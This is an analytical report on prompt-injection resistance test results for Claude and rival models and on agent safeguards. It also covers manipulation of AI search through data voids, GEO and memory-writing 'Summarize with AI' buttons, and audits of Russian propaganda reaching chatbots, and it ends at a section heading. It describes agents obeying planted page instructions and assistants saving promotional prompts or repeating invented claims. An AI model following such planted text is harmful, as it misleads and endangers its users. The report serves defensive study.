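Against Fable 5.1, a single attack succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, that 15-attempt chance was 9.2 per cent, and for most of the others it was between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison comes from the company that sells Fable 5.1, although Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan tested Claude without its special protections against prompt injection, while the rival services may have had some of their own, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude.

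All of these attacks existed before the test, however, so a model could do well against them and still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic warns that such tests can give "a false sense of security", so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Shade practised on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then had 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones.

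Shade succeeded in 2.7 per cent of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.9 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios, and at least once in every scenario. Because the model and the scenarios were the same, the difference must come from the attacker, so a low success rate always depends partly on the attacker used in the test.

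The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.9 per cent of its attempts against Fable 5.1. However, when a request seems to involve risky cybersecurity work, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64 per cent of the requests in the test. Every successful attack was against the older model, and none worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be that resistant, or the software, which did not choose requests at random, may have diverted the attacks that were most likely to succeed. The overall figure is the relevant one for users, because the product diverts their requests in the same way.

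Anthropic describes this test as highly permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system is set up, and repeated attempts increase the risk of discovery. Both points are fair, though the second is weaker on the open web than in a private system. Thousands of agents can visit a single page, and each visit is another attempt that requires no further action from the page's author.

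### Newer models compared with older ones

The clearest evidence of progress comes from tests in which the same attacker faces two models. The table below shows the share of attempts that succeeded in two such comparisons by Anthropic, one from July and one from September 2026. In all of these tests, the models reasoned before answering and had no special protection against prompt injection. "Computer use" means the agent operates a computer through its screen.

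| Type of task | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.0% | 0.6% | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | – | – | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Computer use | 7.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 31.5% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 2.6% |

Opus 5 was about ten times as resistant as Opus 4.8, released two months earlier. The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was more uneven. Their nearly equal scores in the first coding test are weak evidence of how resistant either model is, because Anthropic's software sent at least 95 per cent of each model's requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

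Only the models within each pair can be compared, because the July tests did not pass requests to an older model and the attacks and scenarios changed between the two rounds. In Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 had a 15-attempt rate of 2.0 per cent in July and 4.8 per cent in September, by which time Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had become worse.

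With that caution, earlier results suggest that resistance to planted instructions in computer use improved greatly over the year. VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, rising to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, each of which allowed 200 attempts. Resistance in coding appears to have worsened, since every attack on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in February. The later tests were probably harder, as Shade's development suggests.

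The newest or most capable models are not always the most resistant. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on a browsing agent succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos 5, which belongs to its most capable class of models, and 0.9 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, from a less powerful line. Khodayari and colleagues found that small models were the least resistant. Together, the two results suggest that training for resistance can matter more than general ability.

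Other companies' progress is harder to follow. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in May 2026 and found that OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks on one type of task, while Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had one set of tests. Gray Swan's benchmark provides some of the missing data and shows no clear improvement between two successive OpenAI models. According to Anthropic, the 15-attempt rate was 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 20.0 per cent for the strongest version of GPT-5.6. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

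### Confirmed harm and demonstrations

None of the surveys has established that a planted instruction harmed a user. They record what people wrote on their web pages, and the experiments show how models respond to such text in tests.

In March 2026, Unit 42 described the real cases known until then as mostly minor or anecdotal, in contrast to the serious attacks that researchers had shown to be possible. It argues that the cases it found are more serious because some attackers were trying to make money or get a scam approved. But those aims aren't evidence that the attacks worked, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success even for its most serious case, the fake advertisement for military glasses.

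The best-documented successes are demonstrations, such as the early attacks on Bing's chatbot by Greshake and colleagues and experiments by Riedl, Narayanan and Roose on their own websites. Unit 42 also cites a demonstration by the browser company Brave against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. These demonstrations show that text on a web page can steer a product people use, but not that criminals have done this to an unsuspecting user.

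The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Someone whose agent leaks a password may never connect the leak to a page the agent read weeks earlier, and a company that discovers an incident may not disclose it. But if such attacks often succeeded, some victims or investigators would probably have traced one by now.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Since no model resists every attack, designers also try to limit the damage, as David C advises. Anthropic considers any agent vulnerable if it can both read private data and act on its user's behalf. Removing either ability makes theft much harder. For example, an agent that summarises public pages but can't open its user's email can't leak the messages in it, even if it obeys a planted instruction.

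Suppose the tourist's agent is ordering a loaf of bread when it reads a page telling it to send 5,000 dollars to the page's author. If the payment program refuses anything above 20 dollars, the transfer fails even though the agent tried to make it. The limit works because the program is separate from the model and checks the amount without reading the page, so nothing written there can change the limit. The agent could still waste 20 dollars, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also stop it from buying the bread. All such restrictions involve this trade-off, because an agent needs some power to be useful.

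With a confirmation request, the program shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for approval before the agent pays, sends a message or deletes a file. A tourist who expected to pay for bread will probably refuse to send 5,000 dollars to a stranger. Confirmation works best for actions that are rare, serious and easy to understand. A user who has to approve dozens of routine steps may start to approve them without reading. The agent may also describe an action misleadingly, which is the danger Franklin and colleagues had in mind when they listed the human supervisor as a target. The confirmation screen should therefore show the actual recipient and amount rather than rely on the agent's description.

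Some products now automate part of this checking. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines a filter that looks for planted instructions in incoming material with a second program that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In its September browsing test, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without the protections, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and with auto mode none did. In July, the same kind of protection reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

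No attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios, but the success rate in similar ones could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The testers had also developed their attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to auto mode. The filter is considerably weaker by itself. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, it reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.9 to 12.8 per cent, but at least one attack still worked in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

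None of these controls would catch an order the agent placed because of the bakery's invented prize. The price is within the spending limit, the recipient is correct, and the tourist will confirm the order.

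## Can a web page change what AI search recommends?

A single web page can change what AI search tells people, most easily when few other pages cover the subject. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page for each of 56 invented claims, and material from those pages appeared in 31 per cent of the answers they collected. A new page has much less influence over questions that many sites already answer, such as which product to buy. Businesses still try to gain that influence, and some pay for help.

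### How AI search chooses its pages

AI search works in stages, and a page can drop out at any of them. The system first decides whether to search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites tests in which ChatGPT answered without searching 57.8 per cent of the time. When the system searches, it ranks the pages it finds and gives the language model text from only the highest-ranked ones.

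The chance that an answer cites a page is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the tourist's question about bread triggers a search half the time, the search finds the bakery's page one time in five, and the model cites the page half the time when the search finds it. The bakery then gets a citation in one answer in twenty (1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2). Many published success rates cover only the last stage, so they are far higher than the rate a website owner would see.

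At that last stage, relevance tends to count for more than trustworthiness. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, which Martinez reviews, models strongly preferred pages that addressed the question directly, often over pages with the scientific references or neutral tone that people take as signs of reliability. A page that calls the bakery's rye loaf the best in town answers the tourist's question more directly than a newspaper's history of local baking.

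Readers can only partly check an AI search answer by following its links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examines the AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary results. Nearly 30 per cent of the domains cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of those results, though the cited domains were generally more credible than the ordinary results beside them. The cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the 98,020 claims that the study extracted from the summaries.

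Someone who wants to influence an answer may not need their own website. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten Chinese and English-language AI search services and collected 17,211 citations. Depending on the service, between 20.5 and 70.8 per cent of these went to 20 domains. Many of the most cited domains, such as Reddit and YouTube, publish what their users post. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a service's ten most cited domains.

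### Data voids

Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in ordinary search engines before chatbots could search the web. A search engine ranks pages by comparing them with one another, which offers little protection when only one page is relevant. On a results page, a reader may notice an odd mix of blogs and forums with no familiar sources, but an AI answer can present the same poor material in a confident paragraph.

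Guerra and colleagues built their test around the five kinds of void that Golebiewski and boyd had identified.

| Kind of void | Why reliable pages are missing | An invented claim from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Reporters have not yet covered the event | Small aircraft at a 2026 air show were always red |
| New term | Someone has only just coined it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" are places free of sensors and automated decisions |
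| Outdated term | Writers have dropped it, but people still search for it | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit, now protect pregnant women's emotional security |
| Fragmented concept | Reliable pages use another name for the same thing | Apps use "dual-proof login" (really two-factor authentication) |
| Loaded question | No expert has bothered to answer the accusation | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside |

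The researchers chose harmless claims and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them. They then put the pages online and asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's AI search model, Sonar Pro, about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Sceptical wording helped only slightly. The study was large enough to rule out big differences between tones or models, such as a halving of the odds, but not small ones.

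The prominence of the site mattered much more. The 41 of the 56 pages that were on more visible sites appeared in 42.3 per cent of answers. That is enough to account for practically all the successes, so the other 15 pages, on new sites that search engines had to find on their own, must have almost never appeared.

Only 26.8 per cent of the planted material that the models used or cited came with a warning that the claim was doubtful. Roughly 22 per cent of all answers therefore contained an invented claim without a warning.

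These rates apply to people who have already heard the claim. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone, perhaps in an online forum, had prompted the user to look it up, so every question contained the invented term or story. A tourist who asks what the Silver Sieve is would be searching for a term that only the baker has written about. If the town has other bakeries with reviews, a search for good bread would find those too.

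### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, posted an article on his own website about a topic no one else had covered. He ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. The rest of the list mixed invented journalists with real ones who had given him permission.

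He wrote the page in about 20 minutes, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026). Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating its ranking as fact. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). One question is too little to show that Claude generally resists false claims, and it may not have retrieved the page.

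Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's figures showed practically no searches for the topic, which made it easy to dominate. Germain's result is therefore good evidence that one page can decide the answer when little else covers the topic, and the later experiment by Guerra and colleagues confirms this on a larger scale. Germain's result provides little evidence about questions such as which pension provider to choose, where thousands of pages compete.

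The false answers continued after the hoax became public. On 24 February The Donut reported that the ranking still appeared in AI Overviews. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI service she tested still named Germain. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested that his claim had by then gained support from other pages, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false.

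During the same interview, the host searched for traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, the subject of another of Germain's invented articles. AI Overviews described two of his fictional officers. Ticong (2026) returned to the story in May in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* but did not repeat the test, so it is unclear whether or when the hot-dog ranking disappeared.

### When a page has competition

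Liu and colleagues directly compared subjects that had no existing coverage with one that people already discussed widely. In April 2026 they wrote articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on the widely discussed subject. They published the articles on nine public platforms, chosen because AI search often cited them. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers, so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They then questioned the ten AI search services for a week.

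| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a distinctive detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a service first cited an article on that topic, so they leave out services that never cited one. Over the whole week, 17.5 per cent of the 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5 per cent repeated a distinctive detail. The gap between the empty topic and the others is large, but there was only one topic of each kind, so some of the gap may come from the particular subjects.

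An article could also be cited without shaping the answer. Once ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity had found the articles about the invented concept, they cited them in 35 to 46 per cent of answers but repeated their distinctive details in at most 10 per cent. The questions about the product asked for comparisons and buying advice, and the answers hardly ever included the articles' distinctive details on any service.

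Similarly, AI services can recognise a product but rarely recommend it. Martinez describes a test by Sharma with 112 start-up companies. ChatGPT recognised 99.4 per cent of their products when the question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32 per cent of answers to general questions about what to use. Perplexity's figures were 94.3 and 8.29 per cent. By analogy, an AI search service may describe the bakery as its owner wants when someone asks about it by name, but still recommend somewhere else to the tourist.

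### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is search-engine optimisation aimed at AI answers. Aggarwal and colleagues named it in a November 2023 paper. They took 10,000 queries, gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each, and tested nine ways of rewriting one of the five pages. They measured each page's share of the answer, giving less weight to text that came later in the answer.

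Unaltered pages had an average share of 19.3 per cent. Adding quotations raised the share to 27.2 per cent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 per cent. Repeating keywords, an old search-spam tactic, lowered it to 17.7 per cent.

The widely repeated claim that GEO improves visibility by "up to 40 per cent" comes mainly from the rise from 19.3 to 27.2. Martinez complains that people often present this as a general promise of a high ranking in ChatGPT. The rise is a gain of about eight percentage points in a page's share of an answer, when the model had already received the page. It doesn't mean 40 per cent more readers or a better chance that a search will find the page.

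The five pages' shares always add up to 100 per cent, so any share one page gains comes from the others. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to a page, its share rose by 115.1 per cent if it had ranked fifth, but fell by 30.3 per cent if it had ranked first.

Later studies have been much less encouraging for people who sell such advice. In 2025 Puerto and colleagues tested rewriting methods on about 1,900 queries in six subject areas. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement, few enough that chance could explain some of them. The gains also shrank as more competing pages used the same methods.

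In 2026 Kim and colleagues tested the search and ranking stages as well, using a collection of 171,003 documents. Optimising the body of a page made it about 9 per cent less likely to be among the top 20 results and reduced its final citations by 6 per cent. A rewrite that makes the answer-writing model more likely to cite a page it is given can therefore also make the search less likely to find that page.

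Evidence from live services is thinner. Guerra and colleagues compared relevant pages that ChatGPT retrieved with relevant pages it did not. Pages with statistics had about twice the odds of being retrieved, and pages stuffed with keywords had well under half the odds. Because the study compared existing pages, other differences between them may explain these results.

Martinez cites a website where visits by people coming from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after its owners optimised some of the pages. Visits to the unchanged pages grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. A statistical model gave an estimate of 1.82-fold for the extra growth due to the changes, but a check on an earlier period suggested that chance could have produced a similar difference.

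Dishonest rewriting can have larger effects, at least once the model has the page. In 2025, Nestaas and colleagues raised the rate at which a commercial AI system recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 kinds of manipulation on 600 recommendation tasks in which a seller's page promoted a flawed product. The most effective of these raised the recommendation rate for the flawed product by 83.2 percentage points, but the test began after the page had been retrieved. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that such tests are hard to compare, because some allow much more freedom to alter a page than others. A high score may therefore reflect that freedom rather than a better method.

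### Promotion in practice

Ranked lists are a common form of promotion, and AI search cites them often. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that lists of the "best" products or services made up 35.7 per cent of the citations to articles and similar content. Many companies publish such lists on their own websites and rank themselves first, much as Germain did.

The lists may now help their publishers less than the publishers hope. Lily Ray, the search consultant whose tip had led Germain to his experiment, tested 100 questions about business software. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that when Google's AI answers cited a list by a company that had ranked itself first, they left that company out of their recommendation 83 per cent of the time. In those cases the company's list had supplied Google with information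 about its rivals. Ray, Rijo notes, sells advice to businesses that Google has penalised, so she has an interest in saying that the practice backfires. Her figure also implies that the practice still worked, or at least did no harm, in about one in six of the answers that cited such a list.

Other businesses pay others to post for them. Liu and colleagues paid a generative engine optimization (GEO) company 14 dollars to promote an invented research topic. The company put 13 posts on five public platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited a post within the hour. This shows that the service exists and can work, but one purchase on a topic with no competing content can't show how often it works.

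*GEOHunter* (2026) examines a network that promotes real businesses, including sellers of liver and lung pills, clinics and a stock-advice firm. The researchers asked nine questions a customer might ask, such as which brand of liver pill is good, and compared how often the answers named the network's client with how often they named a rival or other comparison business.

| Service | Answers | Named the client | Named the comparison business |
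|---|---|---|---|
| 360 AI Search | 27 | 44% | 48% |
| Google AI Overviews | 27 | 44% | 70% |
| Google AI Mode | 27 | 26% | 96% |

The clients did appear in many answers about health and money, where bad advice can do serious harm. But the comparison doesn't show how often they would have appeared without the network. Several of the comparison businesses were the names that had come up most often in an earlier round, which would make their rates high. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) explains why an audit of this kind can't separate the effect of a brand's reputation from that of its pages' content. To separate them, the paper kept a set of pages fixed and changed only the brand name on one page or the way that page was written.

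Germain also found serious cases during his BBC investigation. He told Scientific American that AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study a company had put online, and that answers to some financial questions relied on sponsored content. Neither these cases nor *GEOHunter* shows how many people acted on what they read.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence future recommendations through the customer's own assistant. Several assistants now have a memory, where they save facts and preferences to consult in later conversations. A company that gets itself saved there as a trusted source could affect answers long after the user has left its website.

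In February 2026 Microsoft reported finding more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that were meant to make AI assistants favor a company. Some press reports wrongly gave the figure as "over 50 companies". The prompts were in links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled message that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a reliable source or to recommend it.

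Unlike the promotional instructions that researchers have found in crawls, this text reaches the model as a message from the user rather than as part of a web page. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not be enough to stop it, because assistants are designed to follow users' instructions.

Microsoft's researchers found the prompts over 60 days while reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. All of them came from real businesses, including health and financial services and a security company. The researchers traced the trend to free tools that website owners can install. Links in email are a poor basis for estimating how common the buttons are on the web.

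They are also only attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its assistant, Copilot. Copilot now filters known forms of such prompts, and users can inspect and delete what it has saved, though this helps only those who think to check.

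### Where honest optimisation ends

The companies behind the buttons would probably call them marketing, while Microsoft compares them to search spam and to adware, software that forces advertisements on its users. There is a similar disagreement about GEO as a whole. A business that states its prices clearly and supports its claims helps both the AI system and the customer. *Generative Engine Optimization* recommends doing both, and the 2025 comparison of AI search services also advises brands to seek coverage from independent publications. The services strongly favoured such coverage over brands' own pages, a preference that people can also use by inventing coverage.

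Martinez proposes four tests that an honest change to a page should pass. First, the facts and qualifications must remain true. Second, any statistics, reviews and references must be genuine. Third, the page must inform its readers and not give hidden orders to a model. Fourth, its author must disclose commercial interests and treat competitors fairly. The bakery's invented prize fails the first test, and a hidden line telling AI assistants to recommend the shop fails the third. A clear list of loaves and opening hours passes all four.

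Google's definition depends more on purpose. Its spam policy covers techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. But everyone who optimises a page wants more prominence, so purpose alone cannot distinguish the baker listing her opening hours from the baker claiming a prize. Martinez's tests distinguish them more clearly, but someone still has to check whether a claim is true, and researchers have often failed to do this. He notes that the founding experiments added statistics and references to pages without strongly requiring them to be accurate.

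Disclosure is the hardest of the four to apply. A visitor to Germain's website could see that the man who ranked himself first also owned the site, and might discount the ranking. An AI answer can repeat the ranking without saying who wrote it, so a company can be fully open on its own page and still reach customers who never learn that it praised itself. In such cases the AI search service can fix the problem more easily than the author can, by stating whose opinion it is repeating.

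### What the search companies do about it

On 15 May 2026 Google made explicit that its spam policies cover AI answers. The change introduced no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The policy now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, and it may rank a violating site lower or remove it from results. The same policy bans several older practices that also affect AI answers, including cloaking, hiding text and mass-producing pages of little value to readers.

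Google has kept adjusting its rules and enforcement since. Rijo counts four spam updates in 2026 up to early October, and on 1 October Google told website owners that it is critical to check AI-generated content by hand before publishing it. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that later in October Google extended its advice on spam posted by users to tools that let people publish shared pages, AI-generated content or web apps. That change addresses part of the problem Liu and colleagues identified. When an AI service relies on large public platforms, the platforms decide who may post, and the AI company has to find the misleading posts among millions of ordinary ones.

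Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, also doubts that Google can easily enforce the policy at the source. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) gives a reason to expect this difficulty to last. Forums and reviews contain answers found nowhere else, so excluding them makes a system less useful, but including them exposes it to whatever their users have posted.

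An AI service can instead judge each page just before it writes an answer. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes that the model first sort search results into those it may use as evidence, those it may use only as a last resort, and those it must ignore. Martinez warns that a filter that is too strict about promotion could penalise small publishers that describe their products honestly, while a lenient one would favour those who can produce a lot of content.

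Filtering is harder in a data void, because the suspicious page may be the only one available. The model should either ignore the page and say it found no reliable information or, if it uses the page as a last resort, tell the user that the whole answer rests on one unverified source.

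## Has propaganda planted for chatbots worked?

Chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda and link to the websites that carry it, but nobody has shown that this happens because the propaganda was planted for them. In audits since 2025, the share of answers repeating a false claim has ranged from 5 to about 70 per cent. Much of that variation comes from which questions the testers chose and what they counted as repeating a claim.

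Most of the debate concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish only material copied from Russian state media, official sites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. In February 2024, Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb in July 2025.

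### Fifteen million articles and few readers

By 28 October 2026 the Pravda network had published at least 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). Despite exposure and sanctions, the sites were still adding about 18,000 articles a day.

Hardly anyone visits these sites. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) reports that the site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The site published 3,474 articles in two days the following month. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. The sites had no search function, pictures overlapped, and some of the machine translation was plainly wrong.

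The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network's most likely audience was search crawlers and the programs that collect training data. It called this LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with propaganda so that language models absorb or cite it. It also considered two other motives, either of which could coexist with the first. The network might be saturating the web so that people see its claims often, or making one claim seem to come from many separate sources.

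The inference is reasonable but far from certain, because a cheap automated operation whose managers cared mainly about output would also produce ugly pages that nobody reads. The project also counts the timing as evidence, dating the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. But NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) puts the launch in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

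The articles can also reach people who never visit the sites. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia, about four-fifths of them on Russian and Ukrainian pages.

### Plans to influence chatbots

Other Russian operations have left clearer evidence of intent. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

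*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026. One plan for Germany claimed 200,000 web pages and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. A proposal for Armenia described a copy of Wikipedia with Russia-friendly passages inserted into the most-read pages. European officials and researchers believe the files are genuine, and Bloomberg News confirmed that the 42 websites in the screenshots existed.

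These files leave little doubt that some Russian propagandists want to influence chatbots, but they don't show that anyone succeeded, and they don't come from the organisation behind the Pravda network. A firm also has reason to set impressive targets to please a client. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

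### Two audits with very different results

Evidence that the propaganda worked has to come from what chatbots tell people. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three types of prompt for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and a "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues gave 13 prompts to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each prompt four times in each country.

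| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers that linked to the network | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The choice of prompts explains part of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's answers were to a user trying to produce misinformation, and another third were to a user who assumed the false claim was true. For example, when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had, though the ban never happened.

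Alyukov and colleagues adapted five of NewsGuard's prompts and wrote eight of their own. According to the appendix, *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (2025), the new prompts concerned NATO forces in Ukraine and American biological laboratories. Five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and the other three covered broad claims that news organisations had widely debunked. Those three should be easy for a chatbot to answer correctly, but they can't account for much of the difference. Even if all 21 false answers came from the other ten prompts, the rate for those ten would be only 6.6 per cent.

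How the testers coded the answers may matter more. Suppose the tourist asks whether the bakery won the Silver Sieve, and a chatbot replies that it reportedly did, but that the claim is worth checking. NewsGuard would count that answer as misinformation because it repeats the claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues would probably not count it, because the chatbot didn't confirm that the bakery had won.

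A newer audit measured, in the same set of answers, both how often models repeated a false or contested claim and how often they presented it as true. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked two models about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media don't. Each model gave 128 answers about such claims. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70 per cent of its answers and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. Claude presented the claim as true in only 28 per cent of those cases and Mistral in 48 per cent, or 20 and 34 per cent of each model's 128 answers.

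The higher figures include answers that a careful journalist might have written. When GDI asked whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian village, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. With that much variation, asking a question once is a poor test of a model.

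The two 2025 audits also tested different sets of chatbots at different times. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report appeared. By then, publicity about the false claims could have given chatbots better pages to cite, and some developers could have blocked the network's sites. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributed.

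### The argument over method

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing claims that a chatbot repeated with claims it had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is slightly overstated. NewsGuard classes an answer that labels a claim as misinformation as a debunk, so the dispute is about answers with milder warnings.

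NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because people ask chatbots to confirm what they already believe and propagandists use them to write false stories. NewsGuard also expects later tests to give different results, as debunking articles appear and companies update their models. It says it has given researchers prompts on request.

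That is a good reason to test hostile prompts, but not to average them with neutral ones. The 33 per cent figure applies only if each kind of user is equally common, and no one knows how common they are. The 5 per cent figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use either, because it comes from just 13 prompts that the researchers chose. Each prompt was repeated 32 times, so the 416 answers are less informative than answers to 416 different prompts would be. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

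NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it licenses its data to AI companies as a safeguard. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (December 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Russian operations 20 per cent of the time. A system with NewsGuard's data added repeated none of them, but that data included rebuttals of the claims in the test.

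### Data voids and who creates them

All 34 links that Alyukov and colleagues found came from the ten narrow prompts, not the three about widely debunked claims. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of prompts, so they attribute the links to data voids.

This comparison can't separate the two explanations well, because propaganda would rarely surface in answers on topics with thorough news coverage, even if its publishers had written it for chatbots. A data void explains when a planted page is likely to reach an answer, but not who published it or why.

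Propagandists can also create a data void on purpose by inventing a story that no reliable source has covered. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a case in which Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark's military told NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor, that it had no such instructor, but several chatbots reported his death as fact.

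Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that the Pravda network works this way. They argue that a network exploiting voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a fair point about the network's own strategy, but it doesn't apply to the outlets the network copies, which can invent a story and leave the network to spread it.

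The network's articles are also less concentrated on false claims than some descriptions suggest. Much of its output is ordinary news from Moscow's perspective. When the American Sunlight Project examined 100 articles from the US site, 20 were about an air crash in Washington. A NewsGuard executive said that the network had published an average of about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims, but that figure seems to come from dividing 3.6 million articles a year by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had identified, which assumes that every article repeated one of them.

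### Does the network cause the false answers?

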